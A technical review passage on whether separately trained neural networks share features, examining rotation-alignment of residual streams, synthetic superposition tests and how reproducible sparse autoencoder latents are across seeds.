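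The GPT-2 counts refer to neurons in the MLPs. The residual stream has no neurons in this sense, because the architecture gives it no preferred axes. If we multiply the stream by a rotation $Q$, replace every matrix $W$ that reads from it with $WQ^{-1}$, and replace every matrix $V$ that writes to it with $QV$, the model computes the same function, apart from small complications in normalisation. Training can still favour some axes, and Brown and colleagues mention evidence of unusually large activations along single axes in some transformers.

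*Contravariance Theory* derives matching MLP neurons and attention heads, but no matching axes for the residual stream. It suggests that Kapoor and colleagues found no privileged axes in vision transformers because they looked in the residual stream.

Two further experiments fit this account. Brown and colleagues trained an image network, copied its first two blocks into a second network, froze them and trained the rest from a new seed. Sharing just these blocks made the two networks' neurons match much better, in both a vision transformer and another design with a residual stream. The early blocks seem to set arbitrary directions that later blocks then use. In *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores*, Schiffman (2026) found that small transformers trained separately on the same random process perform the same three-dimensional computation in nearly perpendicular subspaces.

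A rotation is therefore enough to explain a low unit-matching score in the residual stream, without any superposition.

### One rotation between nine language models

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested whether the residual streams of separately trained models differ only by a rotation. The study used nine seeds of Pythia-70m, a language model with six layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one model's activations and used it to reconstruct the other models' activations. Explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the mean activation, was below 0 at most points in the network.

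McCann then ran the same batch of text through both models and computed the rotation $R$ that brings one table of activations as close as possible to the other:

$$R = \arg\min_{O}\,\lVert Y_b\,O - Y_a\rVert_F,$$

where $O$ ranges over all rotations. The same autoencoder worked well on the rotated activations. McCann also checked whether individual latents were active on the same tokens in both models. The ranges below are for averages at different points in the network.

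| Measure | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of a latent's activations across models | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Latents with a correlation above 0.5 | 0 to 8% | 15 to 51% |

If the streams were exact rotations of each other, the angles between features would be the same in every seed and superposition would not lower the linear measures there. The explained variance is only weak evidence that they are. In a smaller transformer that McCann trained on bracket matching, the autoencoder also reconstructed random noise, which contains no features but had the same mean and covariance as the activations, with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. The score after rotation can therefore be high even if $R$ does little more than line up the directions in which the activations vary most.

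The correlations are a stricter test because they compare the models token by token. The rotation raises them a great deal, so it captures something the models share. But even a correlation of 0.44 means only about 19 percent of the variance in a latent's activation is shared. In the bracket-matching model, where McCann measured a ceiling, latents correlated at 0.96 or higher within a single network. The remaining gap could come from different features, different angles or latents that respond erratically to small errors, and the study cannot separate these causes.

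McCann further concludes that $R$ is a uniformly random rotation. Part of the evidence is that $R$ is at a distance of 31.99 from the identity matrix, against an expected 32.00 for a random rotation, and that its eigenvalues are spread evenly around the unit circle. However, a reordering of the axes would nearly pass both tests. The distance from $R$ to the nearest reordering is more informative. It is 29.6, which means that the best-matched axes of two models have an average cosine of only 0.14. This supports the view that the stream's axes are arbitrary. But where activations hardly vary, the data barely constrain the fit, so $R$ would look random in those directions whatever the models had learned.

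### Decoder columns that agree too well

Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each model and compared their decoder columns without rotating either set. In the middle layers, the best matches had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. McCann takes this to mean that the decoders match while the encoders read from a rotated space.

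Each decoder column of a sparse autoencoder is a direction in the model's residual stream. If one model's stream is a random rotation of the other's, the directions for a shared feature should be almost perpendicular in the two models. With 4,096 latents in 512 dimensions, even a latent's best match in the other model would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.16.

Autoencoders usually agree less than this, even when trained on the same network. EleutherAI reported that two autoencoders that differed only in their seed shared 53 percent of their latents. Liu found in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* that agreement between seeds is still at chance level when the reconstruction loss has levelled off, and rises only with much longer training.

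The most likely explanation is that McCann's autoencoders all started from the same random weights and did not move far from them. The paper does not report whether they shared a seed, but it does report that training and evaluation used 256 sequences of 256 tokens, or about 65,000 activation vectors, whereas Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion. If each decoder column started in the same direction in both autoencoders and then drifted 16 degrees in unrelated directions, the average cosine between matching columns would be 0.92.

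In that case the cosines would reflect the common starting point and would not be evidence of shared features. If the autoencoders had different seeds, the cosines should fall to about 0.16, and rise again after rotation if the features were shared. The failure of one model's autoencoder on another model's activations does not depend on this, since it involves only one autoencoder. The low correlations after rotation might depend on it, because barely trained latents are poor stand-ins for features.

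### Signs that the angles are partly shared

Other studies suggest that residual streams are at least roughly linearly related. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) trained maps of the form $Wx + c$ between the streams of models from the same family, and found that the transfer preserved performance on downstream measures. These maps can stretch the space, so they need not preserve angles. A map can also preserve performance while losing many rare features.

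*Signal in the Noise* gives more direct evidence about the angles between features. It used sparse autoencoders to find pairs of features that have unrelated meanings but interfere with each other, and some of the patterns appeared in both Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small. Features interfere when their directions overlap, so the two models seem to have some overlaps in common even though they belong to different families. Different seeds of one model may well share more of their arrangement.

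To measure this directly, one would match the features of two seeds and compare the angles between feature directions in one network with the corresponding angles in the other. For real networks, both the features and their directions would have to come from sparse autoencoders, so the result could be no more reliable than the autoencoders.

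## Tests where the true features are known

Latents from two networks may match because both autoencoders recovered the same feature, or because both produced the same artefact. They may fail to match because the networks differ, or because of an error in one of the autoencoders. Researchers can't tell these cases apart in a full-scale network, because they don't know its true features. In a simulation, they choose the features and mix them into neurons, so they can compare every latent with the true features.

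The scores that researchers normally use to judge autoencoders are a poor substitute for knowing the true features, because an autoencoder whose directions are mostly random can score nearly as well as one that has learned them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on language models while holding some parts, such as the decoder columns, at or near their random starting values. These autoencoders explained 79 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 85 percent for fully trained ones, and scored 0.87 compared with 0.90 on an automated test of how interpretable the latents are.

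### Sixty-four features in a few neurons

Longon and colleagues ran the most direct test on the toy networks from the previous section, which compress 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. They generated 10.24 million inputs with an average of 6.4 active features each.

The design follows Elhage and colleagues, but the printed equation apparently contains an error. It applies a ReLU to the neurons but not to the output. The outputs of such a network span only as many dimensions as it has neurons, so superposition would not help it. But the networks with 32 neurons represented nearly all 64 features, so they probably had a ReLU on the output too, as in the original design.

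Longon and colleagues then trained a separate TopK autoencoder on each network's activations, using 80 percent of the inputs. Each autoencoder had 64 latents, one for every feature in the data. The paper does not state $k$, the number of latents that stay active.

Longon and colleagues used the remaining 20 percent of the inputs, about 2 million, for the comparison. They split these inputs into five parts and removed every latent that stayed inactive throughout at least one part. They then computed the soft-matching score on each part and averaged the five scores, separately for the two networks' neurons and for the remaining latents.

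Some deletion like this is necessary, because a latent that is always zero has no correlation with anything. But the score then covers only what the autoencoders found. If both found the same 40 features and their other 24 latents died, the score would be 1.

Comparing latents instead of neurons raised the matching score sharply with 16 and 32 neurons but lowered it with 8. With 32 neurons, the score approached 1, the correct value for two networks that represent nearly all the same features.

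Longon and colleagues attribute the remaining shortfall at 32 neurons to reconstruction errors and to limits on what sparse autoencoders can separate. Errors in both autoencoders affect this comparison. If every latent has a correlation of 0.95 with its true feature and the two autoencoders' errors are unrelated, matching latents have a correlation of only $0.95^2$, or about 0.90.

### The random autoencoder and the check against the features

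A sparse code with 64 units might match better between networks than 32 neurons do just because it has more units and more zeros. To control for this, Longon and colleagues used an untrained autoencoder of the same design, with random weights, for one network and matched its latents with those of the other network's trained autoencoder. The paper plots the control's scores but does not discuss them. The control could not score near 1, because each random latent responds to an arbitrary mixture of neurons and so cannot closely follow one feature.

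The control is less convincing for smaller gains. Two trained autoencoders both adapt to the most common patterns in the data, which could make them agree somewhat even if their latents are wrong. The control doesn't account for this because an untrained autoencoder hasn't adapted to the data. A stricter control would fix the decoder at random directions and train everything else, as Korznikov and colleagues did.

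The check against the true features is more informative. For each feature, Longon and colleagues found the neuron and the latent whose activations correlated most with the feature's value. Averaged over features, the best latent correlated more strongly with the feature than the best neuron did in every network, including those with 8 neurons. The advantage grew with the number of neurons, partly because no latent can recover a feature that the network does not represent.

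This check can reveal features the autoencoder missed, but not latents that match no true feature. It finds the best latent for each feature, so an autoencoder could have twenty such extra latents and still get the same result. Finding them would require searching in the other direction, from each latent to its closest feature.

### Why the score fell with eight neurons

Longon and colleagues suspect that matching fell with 8 neurons because the two networks shared few features. If so, the lower score may be more accurate. In an earlier example, two neurons have a correlation of 0.8 because a shared feature accounts for 80 percent of each one's variance. If each neuron also carries one feature that the other network lacks, recovering the features perfectly gives each network two latents. One matches perfectly and the other not at all, so the score is 0.5, which is the fraction of each network's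 features that are shared. The neurons' correlation of 0.8 made the networks look more alike than that.

Another possible explanation is the size of the autoencoder. It had 64 latents in every case, but a network with 8 neurons represents far fewer than 64 features. The spare latents may have died, in which case the deletion removed them, or they may have split features or fitted interference. Latents that did either of the latter would be unlikely to match across networks. Longon and colleagues' check cannot rule this out because it leaves out spare latents. Repeating the experiment with only as many latents as the network represents features would help to decide between the explanations.

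### Regression from latents to neurons, and from latents to latents

Longon and colleagues also predicted one network from the other with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. They scored each prediction by its correlation with the target. The score generally rose when they replaced only the source network's neurons with latents. When they replaced both networks' neurons, it fell, except in the networks with 32 neurons.

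Regression needs latents only on the source side because a linear map can mix features but generally cannot separate them. If the latents for network $a$ equal the true features $z$ up to order, then network $b$'s activations $y_b = A_b z$ are weighted sums of those latents, and the regression only has to estimate the weights in $A_b$. In an earlier example, a regression from the neurons $z_1 - z_2$ and $z_3 - z_4$ explained half the variance of the neuron $z_3 - z_2$. With a latent for each of the four features, the latent for $z_3$ minus the latent for $z_2$ predicts that neuron exactly.

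Also using latents as the target brings no further benefit of this kind and adds a second autoencoder's errors. Longon and colleagues also suspect that the larger code contains spurious and redundant dimensions that complicate the regression. They argue that the same errors affect matching, but that disentangling helps matching more because neurons match so badly to begin with.

A calculation shows how this could work. Suppose two networks each hold the same 64 features in 32 neurons, in unrelated random arrangements. Suppose also that each latent has correlation $r$ with its feature, and that the latents' errors are unrelated to the features and to each other.

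| Comparison | Neurons on both sides | With latents, $r = 0.8$ | With latents, $r = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, latents on both sides | about 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Regression, latents to neurons | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Regression, latents to latents | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

With mediocre autoencoders, latent-to-latent regression does worse than neuron-to-neuron regression, while the other two comparisons improve. With good autoencoders, all three improve, as they did in the real toy networks with 32 neurons. In the smaller networks, some latents represent features that the other network lacks, so no regression can predict them. The table does not include this effect.

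A gain in latent-to-neuron regression is weaker evidence of recovered features than a gain in matching. Latents are nonlinear functions of the neurons and outnumber them, so they give the regression a richer set of predictors even if no latent corresponds to a feature. The random autoencoder is therefore especially important here, and Longon and colleagues included it, using its latents to predict the other network's neurons.

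### How much an autoencoder can recover without the answers

A low score after disentangling could mean that compression destroyed the features or that the autoencoder failed to find them. Liu and colleagues separated these causes by training some autoencoders with the true features and others without them.

Their simulation has 1,024 features, of which exactly 32 or 64 are active on each input. In the supervised version, they trained a mixing matrix and an encoder together, so that the encoder's output came as close as possible to the true features:

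$$y = Dz, \qquad \hat z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(Ey) + b\big), \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert z - \hat z\rVert^2.$$

The matrix $D$ serves as $A$, and different seeds produce different versions of $D$. This method wouldn't work on a real network, because the loss contains $z$, which is unknown there. It shows what is achievable when training optimizes directly for the right answer.

In the unsupervised version, Liu and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each of two networks. Each autoencoder received only the activations $y$ and learned to reconstruct them, as it would on a real network. It had 1,024 latents, and $k$ equalled the true number of active features. Liu and colleagues then used linear regression to predict one autoencoder's latents from the other's.

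When the autoencoders were trained with supervision, $R^2$ between the recovered features of two networks stayed near 1 as long as the networks had at least $K\ln(n/K)$ neurons, the rough recovery threshold from the section on linear measures. This threshold is about 111 neurons for 32 active features and 177 for 64. At those sizes, regression between the neurons themselves would give an $R^2$ of only about 0.11 and 0.17 if the two networks' arrangements of features were unrelated. The unsupervised autoencoders scored far above the neurons and close to the supervised autoencoders. All the scores declined below the threshold.

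The gap between the supervised and unsupervised scores measures how much worse an encoder does when it has to discover the features from activations alone. Neither lost information nor the encoder's simple form can explain the gap, because the supervised encoder has the same form and recovers the features from the same number of neurons. This reasoning is most reliable when the unsupervised autoencoder works on activations from a trained $D$. Liu and colleagues also used random mixing matrices, which were not optimised to make the features easy to recover, so part of a gap there could come from how the matrix arranges the features.

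The small gap is encouraging because Liu and colleagues trained on only 8,192 inputs, with each feature active in about 256 of them. With 32 of 1,024 features active in each input, Hillar and Sommer's recovery theorem would require examples of more than $10^{60}$ different sets of active features.

However, regression is a lenient way to score the latents. If an autoencoder had one latent for $z_1$ and another for $z_1 + z_2$, a linear map could still recover both features exactly. The high scores therefore show only that the latents of one network contain nearly everything needed to predict those of the other. One-to-one matching would test whether each latent stands for a single feature.

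These results differ from those of Longon and colleagues, whose latent-to-latent regressions mostly got worse. The likely reason is that Liu and colleagues removed the main sources of error. Their networks all mix the same 1,024 features, and the autoencoders have the right number of latents and the right $k$ on every input. The active features also have almost equal strengths. Liu and colleagues drew 1,024 random values between 0 and 1 and kept the largest 32 or 64, so an active feature nearly always has a value above 0.9. In Longon and colleagues' data, a feature can be active at 0.05, which is easy to confuse with interference from other features.

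### Uneven frequencies

Both groups used features that are all equally common. To test how much this matters, Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. The autoencoders had the correct number of latents and the correct average number of active latents. A feature counted as recovered if some decoder column had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the feature's direction.

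When all features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 percent of them. Three other current designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 percent of the variance. One of these, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200 features. It differs from TopK only in selecting the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs. Korznikov and colleagues think that TopK's fixed limit on every input leaves fewer wrong solutions for training to settle on. Longon and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both used TopK, so their results may not apply to other designs.

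Real features vary greatly in how often they occur. When Korznikov and colleagues let the frequencies range from about 6 percent of inputs to 3 in a million, TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other designs recovered 7 to 9 percent. Every design explained about 71 percent of the variance. Almost all of the recovered features were among the most common.

Such incomplete recovery would considerably lower the similarity score between seeds. Suppose two networks share all their features, and their autoencoders recover the same 43 percent of them while the remaining latents are unrelated. Matching would give a score of about 0.43. The shortfall would come entirely from the autoencoders, but it would look like a difference between the networks to anyone who didn't know the true features.

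The test is hard because $K\ln(n/K)$ is about 101 for these data and the network has only 100 dimensions. The near-perfect result with equal frequencies shows that the feature directions could still be learned, so the uneven frequencies must account for much of the loss. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes a related argument, based on theory and synthetic data, that autoencoders generally recover all the true features only if those features are extremely sparse.

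### Dependent features and too few latents

Real features also depend on one another. For example, a picture with a golden retriever always contains a dog. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses synthetic data with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and about 34 features are active at once. Most features belong to trees in which a specific feature can be active only if its more general parent is, and features with the same parent can't be active together. Some features are also correlated across trees, and some features are active much more often than others. The autoencoders have only 4,096 latents because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect real networks to have more features than any autoencoder has latents.

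| Test | Features | Neurons | Active per input | Latents | Equally common | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longon and colleagues | 64 | 8, 16 or 32 | 6.4 on average | 64 | yes | yes |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,024 | varied | 32 or 64 | 1,024 | yes | nearly |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 20 on average | 3,200 | yes, then no | yes |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 34 on average | 4,096 | no | no |

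Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treated each latent as a detector for the feature it resembled most, and scored it with F1, which is 1 only if the detector never misses the feature and never gives a false alarm. None of the five designs they tested averaged above about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the true labels reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features. As in the simulations of Liu and colleagues, the activations contained the information, but the unsupervised method failed to extract all of it.

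In this setting, raising $k$ to allow more active latents made the detectors miss fewer features but give more false alarms, and no value of $k$ removed both kinds of error. Good reconstruction did not identify the best autoencoder either. A design called matching pursuit, which picks its latents one at a time, explained the most variance, but its latents matched the true features poorly. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, this design's reconstructions improved, but its latents moved further from the true features.

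Stronger correlations between features had a similar effect, raising the explained variance and slightly lowering F1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso link this to earlier findings that autoencoders merge correlated features into one latent. Two networks trained on the same data have the same correlations among their inputs, so their autoencoders may merge the same features. This could raise the similarity between seeds, because the merged latents would match well even though neither autoencoder had recovered the features separately.

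## How far sparse autoencoders agree with one another on a single network

If sparse autoencoders recover a network's features, two of them trained on the same activations from different seeds should learn the same latents. Any differences between their latents cannot be due to the network. Every comparison of two networks through their latents includes this kind of disagreement, which lowers the similarity score even if the networks have the same features.

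Agreement between autoencoders on a single network sets a rough ceiling for agreement across networks. Suppose two autoencoders on one network share 40 percent of their latents, and autoencoders on two different networks share 30 percent. The ratio, 75 percent, estimates the share of reproducible latents that represent features found in both networks. This estimate excludes the 60 percent of latents that were not shared even on one network. It is probably too high for features overall, because autoencoders recover common features most reliably, and common features are likely to occur in both networks.

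### When two latents count as the same

The ceiling is only meaningful if the experimenter uses the same criterion to compare latents within and between networks. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) compares three criteria. On input $x$, latent $j$ has activation $h_j(x)$ and adds $h_j(x)\,d_j$ to the reconstruction, where $d_j$ is its decoder column, scaled to length 1.

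The decoder cosine of two latents is $d_j \cdot d_k$. Computing it requires no data, but it is meaningful only if both autoencoders were trained on the same layer of the same network. The same direction can represent unrelated things in two separately trained networks.

Activation similarity measures whether the latents are active on the same inputs:

$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{\sum_x h_j(x)\,h_k(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_x h_j(x)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_x h_k(x)^2}}.$$

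The sums run over all inputs. The result is a correlation computed without subtracting the means. Omitting that step matters little for sparse latents, because two unrelated latents that are each on for 1 percent of inputs, always with the same strength, have a similarity of only 0.01. If each were on half the time, their similarity would be 0.5. Activation similarity can compare latents from different networks, but the result depends on the inputs.

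The output effect of a latent is the change in the network's output when we remove the latent's contribution. If $y$ is the layer's activation vector and $F$ is the rest of the network, the effect is

$$e_j(x) = F\big(y - h_j(x)\,d_j\big) - F(y).$$

Two latents are similar by this criterion if their effects point the same way over many inputs. This is the right test for someone who wants to edit a network by switching latents off. It also takes the most compute, because it requires rerunning the later layers for every latent.

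Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder cosine and activation similarity can disagree completely, even if both autoencoders reconstruct every activation exactly. Suppose a feature occurs in both English and French text, and each autoencoder splits it into an English latent and a French latent. The English latent of one autoencoder and the French latent of the other have a decoder cosine of 1, but they are never active together. Conversely, if two features with perpendicular directions always occur together at equal strength, a latent for one and a latent for the other have an activation similarity of 1 and a decoder cosine of 0.

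If the rest of the network were linear, with matrix $J$, the similarity of two latents' output effects would be $\rho_{jk}$ times the cosine between $Jd_j$ and $Jd_k$. Latents that are active on different inputs could not have similar effects, even if their directions were close. Later layers in real networks are nonlinear, so the product is an approximation that holds for small changes.

### How many latents recur

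Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for every autoencoder and changed only the seed for the starting weights.

To compare two autoencoders, they paired the latents one-to-one to maximize the average decoder cosine. They then made a separate pairing using the encoder directions, which determine each latent's score. A latent counts as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. That threshold is far above chance, since the best match among 32,768 random directions in this 768-dimensional space would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15.

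By this rule, two autoencoders shared 42 percent of their latents. The cosines fell into two groups, close matches and poor ones, with few in between. In Llama 3 8B, a much larger language model, two autoencoders with about 131,000 latents shared only 30 percent.

Even with nine autoencoders, about 35 percent of the latents in one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42 percent chance of recurring in each run, only about 1 percent would be unmatched, so latents must differ greatly in how reproducible they are. The most frequently active latents tended to recur in all eight other autoencoders and the rarest in none, although some unmatched latents were active more often than fully matched ones.

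Many unmatched latents are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description predicted the latent's activity with 86.5 percent accuracy. The latent paired with it in the other autoencoder had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10. One autoencoder evidently misses some patterns that another finds.

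Agreement fell as Paulo and Belrose increased the number of latents or the number active at once, and rose with longer training. Autoencoders of the older design, with a ReLU and a penalty on the size of the code, agreed more across seeds than TopK autoencoders did. Earlier studies had reported more than 90 percent agreement on GPT-2, but they used this older design and fewer latents.

### Stable and unstable latents

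Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how reproducible each latent is. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2's residual stream, again changing only the starting weights. They counted a latent as reappearing in another autoencoder if its decoder column had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with any decoder column there. A latent's reappearance rate is the share of the other 95 autoencoders in which it reappears.

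On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other autoencoders. Roughly half of the latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the others. About a tenth were unstable and reappeared in at most 5 percent.

Gerasimov and colleagues compared the effects of switching off stable and unstable latents. They switched off four unstable latents for each stable one, because unstable latents are active less often. Switching off the unstable latents still harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far less than switching off the stable ones. Unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents and 11 percent of those of stable latents, while "phrase" appeared in 4 percent of the descriptions for unstable latents and 32 percent for stable ones.

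This affects how we should read similarity scores between networks. Soft matching, for example, gives every latent the same weight, so many unimportant latents can lower the score. Suvorikova and colleagues generalise soft matching by weighting each latent by its energy (its mean squared activation). They compared autoencoders with different seeds on three small language models. The weakest latents, which held 10 percent of the energy, accounted for 28 to 40 percent of the total disagreement. The strongest, which held half the energy, accounted for 16 to 29 percent.

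Individual unstable latents rarely recur, but together they occupy a region of the activation space that does. Gerasimov and colleagues found the main directions spanned by one autoencoder's unstable latents and used them to approximate the unstable latents of another. This worked almost as well as using the second autoencoder's own main directions. The researchers suggest that the autoencoders find the same region but divide it up differently. However, the region's effective dimension is about 60 to 65 percent of the whole space (80 percent for stable latents), and two autoencoders can agree on such a large region much more easily than on single directions.

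### Why 75 percent and 30 percent can both be right

The average reappearance rate over all latents is the expected share of latents that have a match in another run. The 75 percent from GPT-2 and the 30 percent from Llama therefore measure much the same thing, but under different conditions.

| Network and layer | Latents | Cosines that must reach 0.7 | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | decoder | 75% |
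| Pythia-160M, MLP output | 32,768 | encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B, MLP output | about 131,000 | encoder and decoder | 30% |

Requiring the encoders to match as well can only lower the share of latents that match. One-to-one pairing makes little difference, since Gerasimov and colleagues got almost the same set of matched latents when they required it. The number of latents probably matters, but not always in the same direction. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased it from 16,384 to 65,536, the unstable share rose from 6 to 47 percent in one layer of Pythia-160M and fell from 22 to 9 percent in one layer of GPT-2. Neither study isolates how much each difference contributes, so the figures do not show that autoencoders are more reliable on GPT-2 than on Llama.

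### More training data

More training data improves agreement, but by less and less. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell quickly at first and then levelled off at about 8 percent. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, with the BatchTopK design, an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens shared 2 percent of its latents with the 500-million-token one, under the same rule Paulo and Belrose used. The share rose to 17 percent at 25 million tokens and 29 percent at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to its final quality at 5 million tokens, so good reconstruction does not show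 that the latents have stopped changing.

These percentages compare different amounts of data and give little evidence of how seeds affect agreement. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same number in both autoencoders. With thousands of latents, this is very unlikely to happen by chance, which suggests that the autoencoders had the same starting weights. Autoencoders with different seeds would probably agree less.

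### When autoencoders share a seed

Shared starting weights can make two networks look alike. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) compares language models before and after pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero. Autoencoders trained on the same model with different seeds, on just 1.5 million tokens, agreed on only 1.1 to 3.9 percent of their latents. Autoencoders trained on an original model and a lightly pruned copy agreed on 50 to 80 percent.

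This gap probably arises because Borobia and colleagues used the same seed for both autoencoders when they compared a pruned model with the original, so the latents began in the same directions. They take the gap as evidence that the higher figures reflect what pruning does to the model, but a pruned model should not match the original better than the original matches itself.

Another of their results fits this explanation. In one pruned model, 76 percent of the rarest fifth of latents matched, compared with only 15 percent of the most frequent fifth. Paulo and Belrose, by contrast, found that rare latents recur least across seeds. A decoder column changes mainly when its latent is active, so rare latents would stay closest to their starting directions. If both autoencoders began with the same weights, these latents would therefore match best.

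The problem may be widespread. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, started from the same seed. They suspect that the shared seed helped another group match latents between neighbouring layers.

### Do matching latents have the same effect?

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched latents do the same thing in two vision networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP. He trained five autoencoders with different seeds in each of three settings and paired their latents by decoder cosine. For each of 2,560 pairs per setting, he removed one latent's contribution and recorded the change $\delta$ in the network's output. He then removed the partner's contribution instead and recorded the change $\delta'$. A pair passes if

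$$\frac{\sum\lVert \delta' - \delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert \delta\rVert^2} \le 0.25,$$

where the sums run over the test images.

| Setting | Pairs that pass | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Share of these that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% | 512 | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% | 1,338 | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many latents | 70% | 2,016 | 89% |

Every pair that passed had encoder and decoder cosines both above 0.7, so close directions are necessary in practice. But in DINOv2's sixth layer, 41 percent of the pairs with close directions still failed.

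A formula explains why a cosine of 0.7 is often too low. Li also compared the contributions of the two latents at the layer itself, where the relative error is

$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho.$$

Here $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the activation similarity and $r$ is the strength of the second latent's activations relative to the first's. Whatever $r$ is, the error is at least $1 - (c\rho)^2$, so it can be 0.25 or less only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87. A pair with $c = 0.7$ has an error of at least 0.51 even if the two latents are always active together. Li used an error threshold of 0.25 at the layer to predict which pairs would pass at the output, and misclassified only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

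Some latents that count as shared under the usual rule are far from interchangeable. Checking a match with the formula also takes less compute, because it doesn't require running the later layers.

### Local optima

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to local optima, which are solutions that no small change can improve. Suppose two latents represent the same feature while no latent represents another. Moving one of them to the missing feature would eventually lower the loss, but reconstruction might get worse along the way, and gradient descent does not make such moves. Which latents get stuck like this depends on their initial values. TopK may worsen the problem because a tiny change in a latent's score can switch the latent on or off.

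The starting weights may have a lasting influence because most of the improvement in reconstruction comes early in training. Korznikov and colleagues found that one autoencoder explained 80 percent of the variance after 5 percent of its training, when most decoder columns still pointed close to their random starting directions. It explained 86 percent at the end.

Agreement also depends on the autoencoder's design. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 0.6 percent of latents were unstable in a ReLU autoencoder with a size penalty, compared with 5.3 percent in a TopK autoencoder that reconstructed the activations about equally well. The penalty may favour one of several solutions that are equally good under TopK. That would make the result more reproducible, but the favoured solution would not necessarily be the true one.

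### Feature splitting

In feature splitting, an autoencoder with many latents may replace one general latent with several specific ones. Autoencoders trained from different seeds can split a feature at different points. Suvorikova and colleagues analyse the case where one autoencoder has a single latent for a feature and the other has several, each active on a different part of the inputs. If a part accounts for a fraction $q$ of the general latent's energy, the specific latent for that part has an activation similarity of $\sqrt q$ with the general one, which is 0.71 for each of two equal parts and 0.5 for each of four. Their decoder cosine can still be 1, so splitting lowers scores based on activations, including those used to compare networks, more than scores based on directions.

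Li tested whether splitting explains the pairs that failed. He replaced a latent with the sum of up to eight latents from the other autoencoder, which should work if those latents are parts of the original. This added only five passing pairs in one setting, one in another and none in the third. A weighted sum of all the latents in the other autoencoder added 41 to 62 pairs. The test covers splitting in only one direction, because these replacements can rebuild a latent from its parts but cannot extract a part from a more general latent.

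### Absorption

In feature absorption, a general latent does not activate wherever a more specific latent is active. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a latent for words that start with L, which may not activate on "lion" because a separate lion latent also represents the starting L.

Suppose absorption happens with one seed but not with another. If the lion latent takes over a fraction $\varphi$ of the general latent's energy, the two seeds' general latents have an activation similarity of $\sqrt{1-\varphi}$, which is 0.89 when $\varphi$ is one fifth. The lion latents may differ more, because the one with absorption has to add both the "lion" direction and the "starts with L" direction. If these directions are perpendicular and equally strong, its cosine similarity with a pure lion latent is 0.71, barely enough to count as a match.

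Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of seed dependence. Absorption becomes more common with longer training, but longer training makes autoencoders with different seeds agree more. They also found no absorption in their own autoencoders, though the standard test for it was designed mostly for the residual stream and may miss it in MLPs.

### Correlated features

If two features always occurred together in the same proportions, no autoencoder could distinguish them. A single latent that combines both directions would reconstruct them perfectly and free another latent for something else. Real features seldom occur together so consistently, and a merged latent makes an error whenever only one of the two is present. If that is rare, merging the features and separating them give nearly the same loss, and the starting weights may determine which the autoencoder learns to do.

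Correlations between features can therefore raise or lower agreement. Autoencoders may agree on merged latents where merging is clearly better than keeping the features separate, but they are likely to disagree where the two options are about equally good.

### Features with more than one dimension

Some features may not correspond to a single direction. If a network represents the days of the week on a circle, an autoencoder has to cover the circle's plane with latents that each have one direction, and no set of directions is uniquely correct. Rotating the whole set within the plane may work just as well.

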